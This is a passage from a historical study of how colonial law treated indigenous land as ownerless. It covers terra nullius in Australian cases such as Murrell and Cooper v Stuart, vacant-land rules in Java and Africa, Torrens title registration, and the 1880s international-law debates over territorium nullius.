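The first formal statement of the policy that Banner found comes from a dispute about tax. In 1819 the British government's law officers had to advise whether the governor could tax the colonists or only Parliament could. A king could tax a conquered country on his own authority, but the law officers replied that New South Wales had been neither conquered nor ceded. The Crown had taken possession of it "as desert and uninhabited", so only Parliament could tax the colonists. In 1822 James Stephen, a Colonial Office lawyer, applied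 the same reasoning to whether a later governor could make laws by proclamation. Calling the colony uninhabited therefore protected the settlers' liberties, and nobody involved was asking about Aboriginal land. Lachlan Macquarie, the governor in the tax dispute, knew that Aboriginal people lived there. In 1814 he had set aside land for some of them to farm, partly because British settlement had deprived them of their food.

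### Batman's purchase and the South Australian promise

In 1835 the government had to deal with John Batman's claim to have bought land from its owners. Acting for a group of investors from Tasmania, Batman obtained more than half a million acres around Port Phillip Bay, where Melbourne now stands, from a group of Aboriginal leaders. In return he promised them yearly deliveries of blankets, knives, clothing and other goods. The deeds were in English legal language, and it is uncertain what the leaders thought they were agreeing to. They may have meant to give the visitors temporary permission to use their country.

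Governor Richard Bourke replied in August 1835 by proclaiming any such bargain with Aboriginal people void against the rights of the Crown. Under his proclamation, anyone who occupied the Crown's "vacant" land without permission was a trespasser.

The investors accepted that the Crown had to confirm their purchase, but argued that the land had been the Aboriginal sellers' to sell. Stephen Lushington, a leading barrister and member of Parliament, gave them an opinion that the Crown did not yet own it. The government's own lawyer pointed out that the deal was void whoever owned the land, because Britain had long banned private purchases from indigenous people in its colonies. John Marshall had rejected the speculators' claim in *Johnson v M'Intosh* on similar grounds. That was enough to reject the purchase, but Lord Glenelg, the Colonial Secretary, went further and denied that Aboriginal people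 had any right to sell. He wrote in April 1836 that admitting such a right would "subvert the foundation" of every property right in New South Wales.

The same department took almost the opposite position in the new colony of South Australia. In December 1835 the Colonial Office told the commissioners who were to sell land there that it had no ground for disputing Aboriginal people's title to the soil, and that the king could not sell their land without some assurance that he was doing them no injustice. The letters patent that established the province in February 1836 provided that nothing in them should affect Aboriginal people's right to occupy and enjoy the land that they and their descendants actually occupied.

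The commissioners protested that every other Australian colony had assumed that wandering tribes owned no land. They then agreed to respect Aboriginal ownership "wherever such right may be found to exist", but kept the power to decide where it existed. They instructed their agents to sell no land that Aboriginal people possessed until its owners had ceded it, but nobody ever negotiated a cession. By 1840 the colony had reduced the promise to a rule that let an official, the Protector of Aborigines, choose small blocks before the settlers did and hold them for Aboriginal people's benefit. Governor George Gawler cited the rule as evidence that he recognised their "well defined & very ancient rights", and London approved it.

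A House of Commons committee that examined the whole empire reported in 1837 that native inhabitants had a plain and sacred right to their own soil, and that Britain had taken Aboriginal land in Australia "without the assertion of any other title than that of superior force". Missionaries, newspapers and a former attorney general of New South Wales had been making similar complaints since the 1820s, but the government continued to grant and sell the land after the report.

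### Why the protests changed nothing

The policy had open defenders. The barrister Richard Windeyer argued in the 1840s that Aboriginal people had no property because they had never tilled, enclosed, cleared or planted the land. A South Australian newspaper held that settlers had the same right to be there as Aboriginal people. Others thought the question would soon stop mattering because the Aboriginal population was falling and they expected it to die out. William Pridden, an English clergyman, thought the seizure was wrong but was thankful that it had produced a Christian country.

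Banner puts more weight on what the critics asked for, which was mostly compensation or reserves. Hardly any proposed that the law should treat Aboriginal people as owners who could refuse to sell. Angas testified that the colonists had dispossessed every family they settled among, then suggested setting aside a tenth of the unsold land in South Australia. A board of settlers would own it, and a colonial official would divide it among Aboriginal families.

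He attributes this restraint to the way settlers held their land. Every landowner in Australia had a grant from the Crown or had bought from someone whose title went back to one. If the Crown had never owned the land, none of those titles was valid. A settler raised this problem in a letter to a South Australian newspaper in 1840. If the land belonged to Aboriginal people, he reasoned, the colonists had no title, because nobody had surrendered it to them. He expected the colonists to take up arms if the owners tried to get it back.

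In New England, by contrast, many colonists held their farms under purchases from Indians. In the 1680s the imperial government announced that it would cancel these titles, on the theory that Indians had no title to pass on. Boston merchants protested that on this theory no man in the colony owned a foot of land, and the government gave way. Banner concludes that an early land policy, whether or not it recognizes indigenous ownership, creates owners who will defend it.

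His explanation fits New South Wales in the 1840s better than South Australia. When the Colonial Office wrote to the commissioners in 1835, the province had no settlers whose titles could be upset. The commissioners did have land to sell, and buying it first would have raised the price or reduced their revenue. Existing titles also do not explain why the government never paid compensation, which would have left every settler's farm untouched. Governor Thomas Brisbane told a missionary in 1821 that Britain sent American Indians £30,000 to £40,000 worth of goods a year for their country and ought to pay something in Australia too, but nothing came of it.

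Banner considers one remedy that would have spared the settlers. The government could have kept all past grants valid and recognised Aboriginal ownership of the land it had not yet granted, which is roughly what Australian law did after *Mabo*. In the nineteenth century this would have cost the government its expected income from selling and leasing that land, and it would not have helped the peoples around Sydney, who had lost their land first. The desire to go on selling land therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the fear for existing titles.

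### Murrell and Bonjon

Most of the early court cases about Aboriginal people's status were criminal trials. In 1835 the lawyer for an Aboriginal man named Lego'me, on trial for robbing a settler called Patrick Sheridan, asked Sheridan whether he had been squatting on Lego'me's ground and taking his kangaroos. Sheridan said he believed the ground belonged to the government. The more serious argument was about killings among Aboriginal people, where the judges had to decide whether English law applied at all.

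The Supreme Court of New South Wales at first held that English law did not apply to disputes among Aboriginal people. In *R v Ballard* (1829), it decided that it could not try an Aboriginal man for killing another near the centre of Sydney. Chief Justice Francis Forbes knew of no principle that subjected the people of a newly found country to the laws of its finders in disputes among themselves. Justice James Dowling agreed, and added that an Englishman had no right to deprive an Aboriginal man of property he possessed. The full reasoning remained in Dowling's notebooks until the historian Bruce Kercher uncovered it. In *Recognition of Indigenous Legal Autonomy in Nineteenth Century New South Wales* (1998), Kercher ranks the case among the most important in Australian legal history on the position of indigenous people.

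The same court reversed itself in *R v Murrell* (1836). Jack Congo Murrell was charged with murdering another Aboriginal man, Jabbingee, at Windsor. The prosecution began after Bowen Bungaree, also an Aboriginal man, asked a missionary to take the matter to the attorney general. Murrell's lawyer, Sydney Stephen, pleaded that the tribes had lived under their own customs from time immemorial and that Murrell was not a subject of the king. Under those customs, Murrell would have to stand while Jabbingee's relatives threw spears at him, even if the court in Sydney acquitted him.

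Stephen also argued that the country fit none of Blackstone's classes, since it had not been empty, Britain had never been at war with its people, and they had not ceded it. The settlers had simply come to live among the inhabitants and so, he said, should obey their laws. The inhabitants could hardly owe obedience to English law when it did not let them give evidence or recover the land they had lost. The attorney general answered that Britain held the country by occupation, and that the king's law protected and bound everyone in it.

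Justice William Burton, with Forbes and Dowling concurring, held that the court could try Murrell. Burton accepted that Aboriginal people were entitled to be regarded as free and independent, but he found that in 1788 the tribes had been too few, and too little advanced in civilisation, government and laws, to count as sovereign states. He also said the king had taken possession of a tract of country "before unappropriated by any one". The court did not need that finding about land to decide who could try a murder. Burton took the boundaries of the tract from a proclamation of August 1835, apparently the one Bourke had issued against Batman.

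Burton's text is in Ohio State University's *New South Wales Inquests, 1836* (2008), along with notes from the edition Kercher prepared. The notes describe *Murrell* as apparently the first Australian case based squarely on the idea that the land was unowned. According to the notes, Burton called Aboriginal customs irrational superstition in his drafts, and he corrected the passages on land more than any others. The printed law report, taken from a newspaper, left out his concession about Aboriginal rights and his statement that nobody had appropriated the land. For more than a century, lawyers who looked up *Murrell* therefore found a decision about criminal jurisdiction without its main assumption about property.

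A correspondent of the *Sydney Herald* attacked the ruling within weeks. If a people needed a certain amount of strength or government before it could make its own laws, he asked, how much? The judges had not said, and he presumed that they could not. He also imagined a black nation invading England and executing an Englishman for something he had done to another Englishman. Murrell was found not guilty on the facts, according to Towards Truth's *Rex v Jack Congo Murrell (1836) 1 Legge 72*, an entry in an online archive of Australian law.

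In 1816 Macquarie had forbidden Aboriginal people to carry spears or inflict their customary punishments in or near the settlements. He evidently thought these bans were legally necessary, but the Australian Law Reform Commission notes in *Australian Law as Applied to Aborigines* that under the reasoning in *Murrell* they were not, because Aboriginal people had been subject to British law all along.

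Justice John Walpole Willis reopened the question in Melbourne in *R v Bonjon* (1841), another prosecution of an Aboriginal man for killing an Aboriginal man. He doubted that the court had jurisdiction, reasoning that the tribes had their own laws and that Britain had neither conquered them nor obtained their agreement to live under English law. He made no final ruling before the prosecution lapsed, and his fellow judges and the authorities in London soon made clear that they preferred *Murrell*. *Judge Willis and Mabo* (2012), a blog post by a historian of the case, credits him with anticipating *Mabo* by 151 years. His view of the facts did anticipate *Mabo*, but he questioned whether English courts could try Aboriginal people for crimes among themselves, whereas the judges in *Mabo* did not disturb British sovereignty and recognised a title to land.

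### A coal seam and a public park

The leading cases on land itself had no Aboriginal parties. In *Attorney-General v Brown* (1847), the Crown took a man to court for digging coal near Newcastle, north of Sydney, on land it had granted while keeping the coal for itself. Brown challenged the Crown's title, so the court had to decide whether the Crown had owned the land in the first place. Chief Justice Alfred Stephen held that it had. He stated that the colony's waste lands had belonged to the Crown since 1788 and that "there is no other proprietor of such lands" (quoted in *Mabo* and reproduced in Kenna's *Title and Ownership Distinguished*).

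English lawyers had long said that all land came from the Crown, but in England this was largely a fiction, since people had held land there before there was a Crown to grant it. Stephen thought it was literally true in New South Wales. NFSA's *Crown Land Continued*, a page of the Australian film archive's guide to *Mabo*, attributes the difference to his assumption that the colony had no earlier owner. He did not have to test that assumption, because neither the Crown nor a coal miner had any reason to bring an Aboriginal owner into court.

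A New Zealand court quoted the case in the same year but used it differently. In the judgment printed as *Legal Judgment on Land Claims*, the Crown's full ownership begins "so soon" as the right of the native owner is withdrawn. The court could accept everything Stephen had held about waste land and still recognise a Maori title that came first. Australian judges instead repeated his words as a complete account of who had owned the continent, and the High Court was still doing so in 1975.

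The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, made the best-known statement of the assumption in a dispute over a park. In 1823 the governor had granted William Hutchinson 1,400 acres near Sydney, keeping a right to take back up to ten acres for public purposes. In 1882 the government used that right and fenced off ten acres of the land, which William Cooper then owned. Bar News' *Alexandria Park* recounts an earlier court case, in which the estate's owner tried in the 1850s to stop the city council from interfering with the water that flowed onto it from a nearby swamp.

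In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), the Privy Council held that the rule against perpetuities had not bound the Crown in New South Wales in 1823. Cooper had relied on this English rule, which strikes down some conditions on property if they could take effect too far in the future. The judges applied Blackstone's rule that settlers carry only suitable English law with them. They reasoned that a government that could not foresee where its future towns would need roads and parks had good reason to keep a right to take land back.

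To apply that rule, the judges had to place New South Wales in one of his classes. They described it as a territory "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law", which Britain had peacefully annexed, and added that no land law or tenure had existed there. They cited no evidence for this. Both sides agreed on the facts, and Cooper, whose title came from a Crown grant, had nothing to gain by disputing them.

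The word "practically" implies that some people had been there, and "peacefully" was untrue. In *The Killing Time*, Harring (2018) describes a massive body of historical writing on Aboriginal resistance to the colonists, and says the older picture of a people who stepped peacefully aside is discredited. Banks had predicted before the colony existed that they would step aside, and a century later judges in London treated his prediction as a description of what had happened.

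### Whether it matters who farmed

Since 2014 Australians have argued over whether Cook was right that the people did not farm. In *Dark Emu*, the writer Bruce Pascoe used explorers' journals and archaeological evidence to argue that many Aboriginal people sowed and harvested crops, stored grain, built dams and lived in permanent houses. The anthropologist Peter Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe replied in *Farmers or Hunter-Gatherers?* (2021) that he had quoted his sources selectively and generalized from local practices to the whole continent. In their view, Aboriginal people were skilled hunter-gatherers who managed their land with fire, ritual and detailed knowledge of plants. They knew how seeds grew but did not farm because they did not want to. Sutton and Walshe also objected that Pascoe seemed to accept the old ranking of farmers above hunters.

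The two sides agree on some of the evidence, including that the Gunditjmara people of south-western Victoria built stone channels and traps for eels thousands of years ago, whether or not that counts as farming. Sutton and Walshe's general argument seems stronger, since a practice recorded in some districts cannot show how people lived across the continent. If Pascoe were right, though, Britain would have failed by its own test, and a closer inspection of the country in 1770 might have obliged it to buy the land.

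Ownership should not depend on whether people farmed the land. A ploughed field is useful evidence of a claim because a stranger can see it and usually tell where it ends, but land can have owners and boundaries without fences or crops. Bennelong's island had a known owner, an earlier owner and an intended heir, and the districts Angas described had boundaries that people enforced with their lives.

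British law did not require other owners to farm their land. Robinson, the colonial Protector of Aborigines at Port Phillip, had heard people ask what Aboriginal people could do with their country if they kept it. He answered that they could live on it and enjoy the hunting, as rich men did in England. In *Attorney-General v Brown*, the court found that the Crown had owned all the waste land in New South Wales since 1788, including vast areas that no British subject had yet seen or farmed.

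## Colonial rules that gave undocumented land to the state, 1858 to 1935

In *Attorney-General v Brown*, the judges assumed that the waste land of New South Wales had no owner but the Crown. Other colonial governments wrote a similar assumption into legislation as a vacant-land rule, under which land with no proven owner belonged to the state. The Dutch adopted this rule in Java, King Leopold II's officials in the Congo, the Germans in East Africa and the French in West Africa. Officials applying it did not have to decide whether the inhabitants were capable of owning land. They only had to ask for proof of ownership, and most inhabitants had no title in a form the state recognized.

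### Who had to prove ownership

The simplest version of the rule, in a Dutch royal decree of 1870, made all land in Java "not held under proven ownership" the domain of the state (translation by Dhiaulhaq and Berenschot, 2020). Lawyers called this clause the domain declaration. Suriname, a former Dutch colony in South America, still defines state land in the same Dutch words, most recently in the Government of Suriname's *Besluit Overdracht Domeingrond in Eigendom van voormalig Surinaamse Cultuur Maatschappij B.V* (2025).

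The declaration put the whole burden of proof on the claimant. Dutch officials also took "ownership" to mean full ownership under the Dutch civil code, which very few Javanese farmers had. The farmers held their land under adat, the customary law of the Indonesian islands. A family could have farmed a rice field for generations, with the agreement of all its neighbours, and still lack the required proof.

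The German ordinance of 26 November 1895, kept in the Bundesarchiv's *Land and property acquisitions in German East Africa*, allowed for more kinds of claimant. It treated all land in the colony as ownerless Crown land unless private persons, chiefs or African communities could prove a right to it. A settler who had bought land could show his contract, but a village usually had to rely on what its people remembered. The village also had to convince officials of the government that would get the land if the claim failed.

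In the Congo, an ordinance of 1885 gave vacant land to the state and forbade anyone to evict Africans from land they occupied, but it defined neither "vacant" nor "occupied". Twenty years later, a commission of inquiry that Leopold appointed found that officials had generally counted only villages and cultivated plots as occupied.

France used similar words in West Africa in 1904, when it claimed land that was vacant and without a master. A 1935 decree added that land belonged to the state if nobody had a regular title to it and it had been unused or unoccupied for more than ten years. France did not put the burden of proof on the state until 1955.

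People who could not prove ownership were not always evicted. The Dutch monthly De Gids noted in 1920 that in Java the colony's constitution forbade the governor-general, with some exceptions, to dispose of land that Indonesians had cleared for their own use. Officials called such land "unfree" state domain and left the farmers on it. The rest was "free" domain, which the government could lease to planters for up to 75 years.

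In the Congo, people could stay in their villages but lost the right to what they gathered outside them. Officials reasoned that because the state owned the forest, it also owned the rubber and ivory there. Orders of 1891 and 1892 forbade Africans in parts of the north to collect rubber or hunt elephants unless they delivered the produce to the state. Any trader who bought it from them was guilty of receiving stolen goods.

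### A village with 1,000 hectares

How much land counts as vacant depends on the test of use. A hypothetical village farms 1,000 hectares in rotation, planting 100 hectares each year and then leaving them fallow for nine years so that the soil can recover. In any year, an official who counts only land under crop would recognise 100 hectares as used and declare the other 900 vacant, even though the village plants all 1,000 over ten years.

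If the government leases the 900 hectares to a planter, the villagers have to plant the same 100 hectares every year. Their harvests will probably shrink, and the next official may conclude that they are poor farmers.

Some governments recognised the problem and allowed for fallow land. In 1906 the Congo authorities let officials assign a village up to three times the area it lived on and cultivated. German instructions for East Africa told officials to leave communities about four times their cultivated area. Ignoring the land under houses, the tests would treat the invented village as follows:

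| Test | Hectares recognised | Hectares vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Land under crop this year | 100 | 900 |
| Three times the cultivated area (Congo, 1906) | 300 | 700 |
| Four times the cultivated area (German East Africa) | 400 | 600 |
| Land used in the past ten years (French West Africa, 1935) | 1,000 | 0 |

The village does well under the French test only because its rotation takes ten years. If the soil needed fourteen years of rest, the village would have 1,500 hectares in rotation, and at any time about 400 of them would have been unused for more than ten years. It would also have to show when it had last planted each plot, presumably without written records. None of these tests is much help with pasture or woods where people hunt and collect firewood.

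An official looking at overgrown land often couldn't tell whether it was fallow or had never been farmed, but he could have asked the neighbouring villages, which usually had an interest in knowing where the boundary was. The difficulty of telling fallow land from unfarmed land also affects present-day maps of available land.

### Torrens's register

South Australia changed what counted as proof of land ownership with the Real Property Act. The colony's parliament passed it in January 1858 after a six-year campaign, according to SA History Hub's *Torrens Title*. The Act's main promoter, Robert Torrens, was a former customs officer who had worked with ship registers and thought land could be transferred in much the same way.

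Until then, a buyer got his land by a deed from the seller, and his lawyer had to trace the seller's title back through a chain of earlier documents. A single forged or missing deed could invalidate every later owner's title. Under Torrens's system, land passes when an official enters the sale in a public register, and a government certificate proves who owns it. The entry itself creates the title, and a buyer can normally rely on it without looking into the land's history.

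Torrens told parliament about honest buyers who spent their days "dreading lawsuits, eviction and ruin". He ended his speech with "Carthage must be destroyed!" Croucher (2008), in *Delenda est Carthago*, interprets "Carthage" as anything that hindered quick and reliable land transfers.

Bhandar (2015), in *Title by Registration*, argues that the most radical feature of title registration is that it "renders all prior ownership claims irrelevant". In her account, the colonists could introduce it in South Australia decades before England did because they regarded the land as a commodity without owners. Before settlement began, the commissioners sold 437 orders for 135 acres each, sight unseen, at 12 shillings an acre, for about £35,000 in total. They could also borrow against the land they had not yet sold. Bhandar adds that when the colonists complained about uncertain titles, they never mentioned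 Aboriginal people, whose presence was surely one reason to doubt a title.

Ress, in *Deed Recordation, Title Registration, and Rights to Land*, gives a different explanation. He compares South Australia with seventeenth-century Massachusetts, which introduced the public recording of deeds. Both colonies had promised settlers empty land that turned out to belong to Indigenous people, and he thinks the settlers wanted public records partly because they were unsure of their own rights. The silence Bhandar found fits either explanation, since people may be silent about a subject because it never occurs to them or because it worries them.

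Bhandar is more persuasive about the effects of registration than about its origins. The Crown had been granting Aboriginal people's land to settlers for two decades before the register began, so the register did not start the dispossession. But it accepted only titles that went back to a Crown grant. An Aboriginal family therefore could not enter an older claim, and later buyers had no reason to ask whether one existed.

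A land register can name a community as owner. In 1981, for example, South Australia gave the Anangu people freehold title to about 100,000 square kilometres in the north-west of the state. In the nineteenth century, though, the government decided which claims could go on the register and left Aboriginal claims out.

French officials combined registration with the vacant-land rule. Gbaguidi's *La revendication du monopole foncier de l'État au Bénin* describes registration in what is now Benin as very close to Torrens's Act and by far the most formidable colonial procedure for turning shared land into private property. A 1925 decree created a separate procedure for recording customary rights. It let Africans document these rights, but it also made it easier to treat people without a document as having no claim.

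### The case for clear title

Colonial administrators had practical reasons for wanting the state to own undocumented land. *Domein Verklaring* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2020) explains that the Dutch adopted their agrarian laws of 1870 to promote private investment. Coffee and rubber take years to produce a crop, so a planter wanted a long lease from a landlord whose right nobody would dispute. If several villages claimed the same forest, he might pay one and then face claims from the others.

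Administrators also worried about fraud. Speculators persuaded chiefs to sign documents they could not read, transferring land they did not control. Foreign Office correspondence from the 1890s, signed by Francis Bertie, discusses regulations in East Africa to prevent "fictitious titles to waste or unoccupied land". Preventing such fraud did not require the state to own the land. In North America, the Proclamation of 1763 had dealt with similar frauds by banning private purchases.

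Cornelis van Vollenhoven, a law professor at Leiden, was the best-known critic of the Dutch rule. He attacked it in a 1919 booklet, after the colonial minister had proposed moving the domain declaration from a royal decree into the colony's constitution. According to a review in De Gids, *Indonesische grondrechten en Nederlandsche juristen* (1920), he wrote of a century of injustice and accused the officials who drafted the land laws of bad faith.

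Van Vollenhoven held that Indonesian communities had a right over all the land in their territory, including forest and land at rest. The government's chief adviser on land law, G.J. Nolst Trenité, replied that the claim was exaggerated. In his answer, Van Vollenhoven (1920), in *Bevolkingsrechten op den grond in Indië*, distinguished three circles around a village:

- The outermost was the district that the village policed. Colonial officials had often drawn it themselves, and the village might claim no land rights in its furthest parts.
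- Inside it lay pasture, forest and other land from which the village had long excluded other villages.
- The innermost circle contained the house plots and permanent fields.

He argued that Dutch lawmakers had meant to protect everything in the middle circle. In 1867 the lower house had heavily defeated an attempt to shrink the protected area to the fields and houses. The minister responsible for the 1870 law had then promised to use the wider area as the basis, where land counted as "in use" even if it lay idle for a year or several years. If this history is right, the government abandoned a test that allowed for fallow land when it narrowed the protection to roughly the innermost circle in 1874.

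Nolst Trenité objected that Javanese had no name for the right that Van Vollenhoven described. Van Vollenhoven replied that names were missing throughout adat law. Sharecropping, for example, was common across the islands but had a general name almost nowhere. This seems a good answer, since people can follow a rule for centuries without naming it. Nolst Trenité also pointed out that village territories often touched, so recognising them would leave hardly any land to lease. That might well be inconvenient for planters, but it is a poor reason to call the land ownerless. Van Vollenhoven said that decades of experience showed that villages were willing to cooperate when officials asked.

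The reviewer in De Gids sympathised with Van Vollenhoven but had doubts about his remedy. Van Vollenhoven wanted officials not to interfere with adat, but he also disliked communal landholding, and the reviewer asked what an official should do in a village that preferred it. The reviewer was also surprised that Van Vollenhoven wanted independent judges to interpret the new rules, since so much of his booklet listed judges' mistakes.

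The dispute was still going on in 1932, when De Gids reported that the government considered the domain declaration both indispensable and incompatible with popular rights over waste land. Indonesia repealed the declaration in 1960, but Dhiaulhaq and Berenschot argue that it persists and causes conflict and poverty.

### Southern Rhodesia and Lagos

The Privy Council considered unwritten African claims to land twice in three years and reached very different results. The first case came from what is now Zimbabwe, which the British South Africa Company governed under a royal charter. The company and the settlers' elected representatives disagreed about who owned the land the company had not yet granted to anyone. The judges ruled in July 1918, in a decision published as *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919).

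The company argued, among other things, for a version of the first-taker rule, under which King Lobengula's land became masterless and open to the first comer when its forces defeated him in 1893 and he fled. Sympathisers in Britain paid for a barrister to represent the African inhabitants. He argued that they had owned the land since time immemorial, and that neither legislation nor their own consent had ever ended their title.

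Lord Sumner, who wrote the judgment, called the evidence for the Africans "respectable but slender". The war had limited how much could be collected, but he declined to order a further inquiry. He wrote that some tribes were "so low in the scale of social organization" that nobody could reconcile their ideas of rights with those of civilised society, while others had legal ideas "hardly less precise than our own", which courts could enforce once they had studied them. He placed the people of Southern Rhodesia nearer the lower end of this scale. He described their system of "short tillage and long fallows", under which hardly any occupation lasted long. This was rotation, much as in the invented village, and he treated it as a sign of weak attachment to the land.

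The ranking did not decide the case. Sumner reasoned that if the Africans had only tribal rights, the land was at the Crown's disposal after the conquest. If they had private property, the Crown could still end it, and had done so by opening the country to white settlement. "Whoever now owns the unalienated lands, the natives do not," he concluded. He required the Crown to show how it had acquired the land, rather than applying a simple vacant-land rule, and he accepted conquest as the answer.

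The company also failed to prove ownership, but it could recover what it had spent on governing the country. The Spectator (1918) called the judgment "a model of good law and good sense". According to a written answer in Hansard's *Southern Rhodesia Native Settlers* (1923), Africans could live on the ungranted land outside the reserves if they paid a small rent.

The other case concerned land at Apapa, across the water from Lagos, which the colonial government took in 1913. Amodu Tijani, the head chief of the Oluwa family, claimed its full value on behalf of his community. The colony's chief justice held that he had only a right to manage the land and collect a nominal rent, so the government owed him very little. In the Privy Council's *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921), Viscount Haldane reversed that ruling.

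Haldane warned against a tendency, "operating at times unconsciously", to describe native title in terms that fit only English law. English lawyers looked for an individual owner, but around Lagos land belonged to a community, a village or a family. The chief looked after it somewhat like a trustee and needed the elders' consent to grant any of it to a stranger. Haldane held that a community's right to use its land could be so complete that the Crown kept only limited powers of administrative interference. The government therefore had to pay as if it were buying full ownership, and the money had to go to the members of the community.

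The biggest difference between the judgments is what the judges presumed when there was little evidence. Sumner required the Africans to show that their rights counted as private property before he would presume that those rights had survived a conquest. Haldane presumed that a communal right continued unless someone proved otherwise. He wanted courts to determine what the right included by studying the community's history and customs, and he thought abstract principles were misleading as often as not.

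The facts of the two cases also differed. The king of Lagos had ceded the town by treaty in 1861, and British ministers had told Parliament that they would respect its landowners. The Africans in Southern Rhodesia had no such treaty to rely on. A ruling in their favor would also have had much greater consequences, since it could have called into question the settlement of a whole country. Haldane neither mentioned nor overruled the earlier decision.

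His own ruling had limits. He still used a European category, calling the community's right a usufruct, a Roman term for the right to use and profit from someone else's property. The government also owed nothing for "unoccupied" land unless someone proved that it had been put to certain beneficial uses for at least six months in the previous ten years. The invented village might just pass that test if it could prove when it had planted each plot.

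Haldane had also written that a "mere change in sovereignty" should not be presumed to disturb private owners' rights. Strelein notes in *A mere change in sovereignty* that Justice Brennan relied on this passage in *Mabo*. In the same judgment, Brennan refused to keep ranking peoples as Sumner had.

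## The partition of Africa and the naming of terra nullius, 1884 to 1940

Vacant-land rules determined who owned land in a colony once a European state governed it. International lawyers debated how a state could come to govern a territory in the first place, and the phrase terra nullius comes from those debates. Fitzmaurice found that in the 1880s these lawyers began to write of territorium nullius, meaning territory under no sovereign they recognised, even if people lived there and owned land. Terra nullius appeared occasionally in the same period, for example in an 1899 arbitration between Britain and Venezuela over Guiana, and became common only after 1900.

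### The Berlin rule

Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, mainly to settle the terms of trade on the Congo and the Niger. No African government took part. The German chancellor and the French foreign minister had also put on the agenda the formalities that would make new occupations on the African coast effective (Craven, 2015, *Between law and history*).

The conference dealt with these in two articles, which The World and Japan Database reproduces in English. Under Article 34, a power that took possession of land on the coast, or assumed a protectorate there, had to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Under Article 35, the rule of effective occupation, a power that occupied land on the coast also had to establish enough authority to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, freedom of trade. The German Federal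 Foreign Office notes that raising a flag would no longer be enough to claim a territory.

In a protectorate, a local ruler typically kept control of internal government and handed foreign relations to a European state. The duty to establish authority did not extend to protectorates. The original draft had also covered territories "taken under their protection", but a committee removed those words, according to a report in the yearbook of the Institut de Droit International (2017), an association of jurists. A government could therefore declare a protectorate and warn off its rivals by letter, without paying for the officials and police it would have needed if it had annexed the same coast.

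British officials had already worried about this expense. Robert Meade of the Colonial Office warned, in a minute quoted in Craven's *The Invention of a Tradition*, that annexing the coast between Lagos and Gabon would make Britain responsible for peace and order there. The money would have to come from customs duties, which he doubted English traders would want. Protectorates were also multiplying before the conference met, and in September 1884 *The Times* complained that no map-maker could keep up with them. The Berlin rule gave governments another reason to prefer protectorates, which they were already establishing.

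Scholars disagree about how much the rule mattered. The legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that the conference turned Africa into a "conceptual terra nullius" by silencing African claims to sovereignty. The historian Sybil Crowe thought the rule's importance was grossly exaggerated, since it applied only to coasts, nearly all of which Europeans had already taken, and required little more than notice afterward. Crowe's reading fits the text better, because the articles do not describe Africa as ownerless or say whose land a power could occupy. The American delegate John Kasson had wanted the powers to seek the inhabitants' voluntary consent, but the conference considered the question too delicate to address.

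### Martitz's definition

The Institut took up that question in 1885, when it appointed a committee to turn the Berlin articles into general rules. Ferdinand von Martitz, a German law professor, wrote the committee's report and a draft declaration in nine articles. The first article defined territorium nullius as any region, inhabited or not, that was not effectively under the sovereignty or protectorate of a state in "the community of international law".

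In his notes to the draft, Martitz called it an exaggeration to speak of the sovereignty of "savage or half-barbarous peoples". He held that only a state that recognised international law could cede territory by treaty. He expected Europeans to go on making agreements with African chiefs, and he thought these indispensable for settling in a country. But in his view the agreements did not transfer sovereignty from the chief to the European state. He considered the state's title original, as if it had found the territory without a government.

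This theory fit awkwardly with what European governments were doing. In the cases studied by van der Linden (2017), in *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)*, they relied mainly on treaties of cession and protection, which presuppose that the chief has something to give. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, whom she quotes, later sided with Martitz, holding that colonial soil was free for the taking even where the occupying state had made treaties with chiefs and considered them binding. Governments may have cared little what the chief had transferred, but the treaties they used to keep out other Europeans were useful only if those rivals accepted that a chief's signature had some legal force.

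Martitz did not deny that Africans owned land. He wrote that territorium nullius was "something other than res nullius", and his eighth article obliged the occupying power to respect rights that the inhabitants had acquired. If the occupying power wanted land for itself, it had to get the holders to transfer it.

Martitz's draft nevertheless changed what a people had to prove. Locke and Vattel had asked how the inhabitants used their land, so a family could offer a cultivated field as evidence. Martitz asked whether their government belonged to a group of states that chose its own members. A people that farmed all its land, held courts and collected taxes could still fail this test because other governments had not admitted it to the group.

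The protection for property in Martitz's draft also depended on the new sovereign's good behaviour. Eight years after he submitted it, the German government of East Africa introduced its vacant-land rule.

### The vote at Lausanne

The Institut debated the draft at Lausanne on 7 September 1888, with Martitz absent. The minutes, also published by the Institut de Droit International (2017), show that Édouard Engelhardt, a French diplomat who had written a rival draft, led the criticism of the first article.

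Engelhardt asked what the community of international law was and how a state joined it. Morocco accepted most of the rules but allowed slavery, and Abyssinia and Zanzibar were similar. Everyone counted Haiti as a member, although he thought that, because of its constant revolutions, it offered other states little more security than a tribe would. The American states that Spain conquered had been outside the community but still deserved respect, as Vitoria had argued in 1539.

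Engelhardt's main example was the Egba, who lived between Dahomey and a tributary of the Niger and numbered two million by his account. He read out an explorer's description of their government, in which each town had a body of warriors, a civic council and a chamber of commerce, and the councillors and traders met every week in a municipal house. The towns jointly chose a king, who could propose measures but decide nothing alone. Martitz's article would make their country territorium nullius, but Engelhardt said the Egba met Cicero's description of the nations with which Rome made treaties, since they had a commonwealth, a senate house, a treasury and the consent of their citizens.

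He also asked whether the Institut meant to approve force and plunder against peoples who had no fixed territory. He proposed deleting the article.

The German jurist Ludwig von Bar agreed, saying that the rule went further than anything the first European conquerors had claimed in America. The chairman, Alphonse Rivier, proposed a milder reading, in which the community included every state with which Europeans made treaties, such as Morocco, China and Korea, and the article left out only "true savage hordes". He suggested dropping the reference to the community and referring only to land under no state, but added that a nomadic tribe was not a state. The French jurist Louis Renault thought this too vague. He said that European powers were already too inclined to respect only the rights of peoples with whom they had formal treaties.

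One member, the Italian Guido Fusinato, defended the article by arguing that territorium nullius was to sovereignty what res nullius was to property. Private law regulated how people acquired unowned things, so international law should regulate how states acquired ungoverned territory, and it needed a definition of such territory to do so. A French judge, Louis-Joseph Féraud-Giraud, replied that a res nullius could not, by its nature, be privately owned. This was true of Roman temples, but a wild boar was also a res nullius, and it became the property of whoever caught it. The weakness in Fusinato's analogy is instead that a wild boar has no owner until someone catches it, whereas the Egba were already governing themselves when the Europeans arrived.

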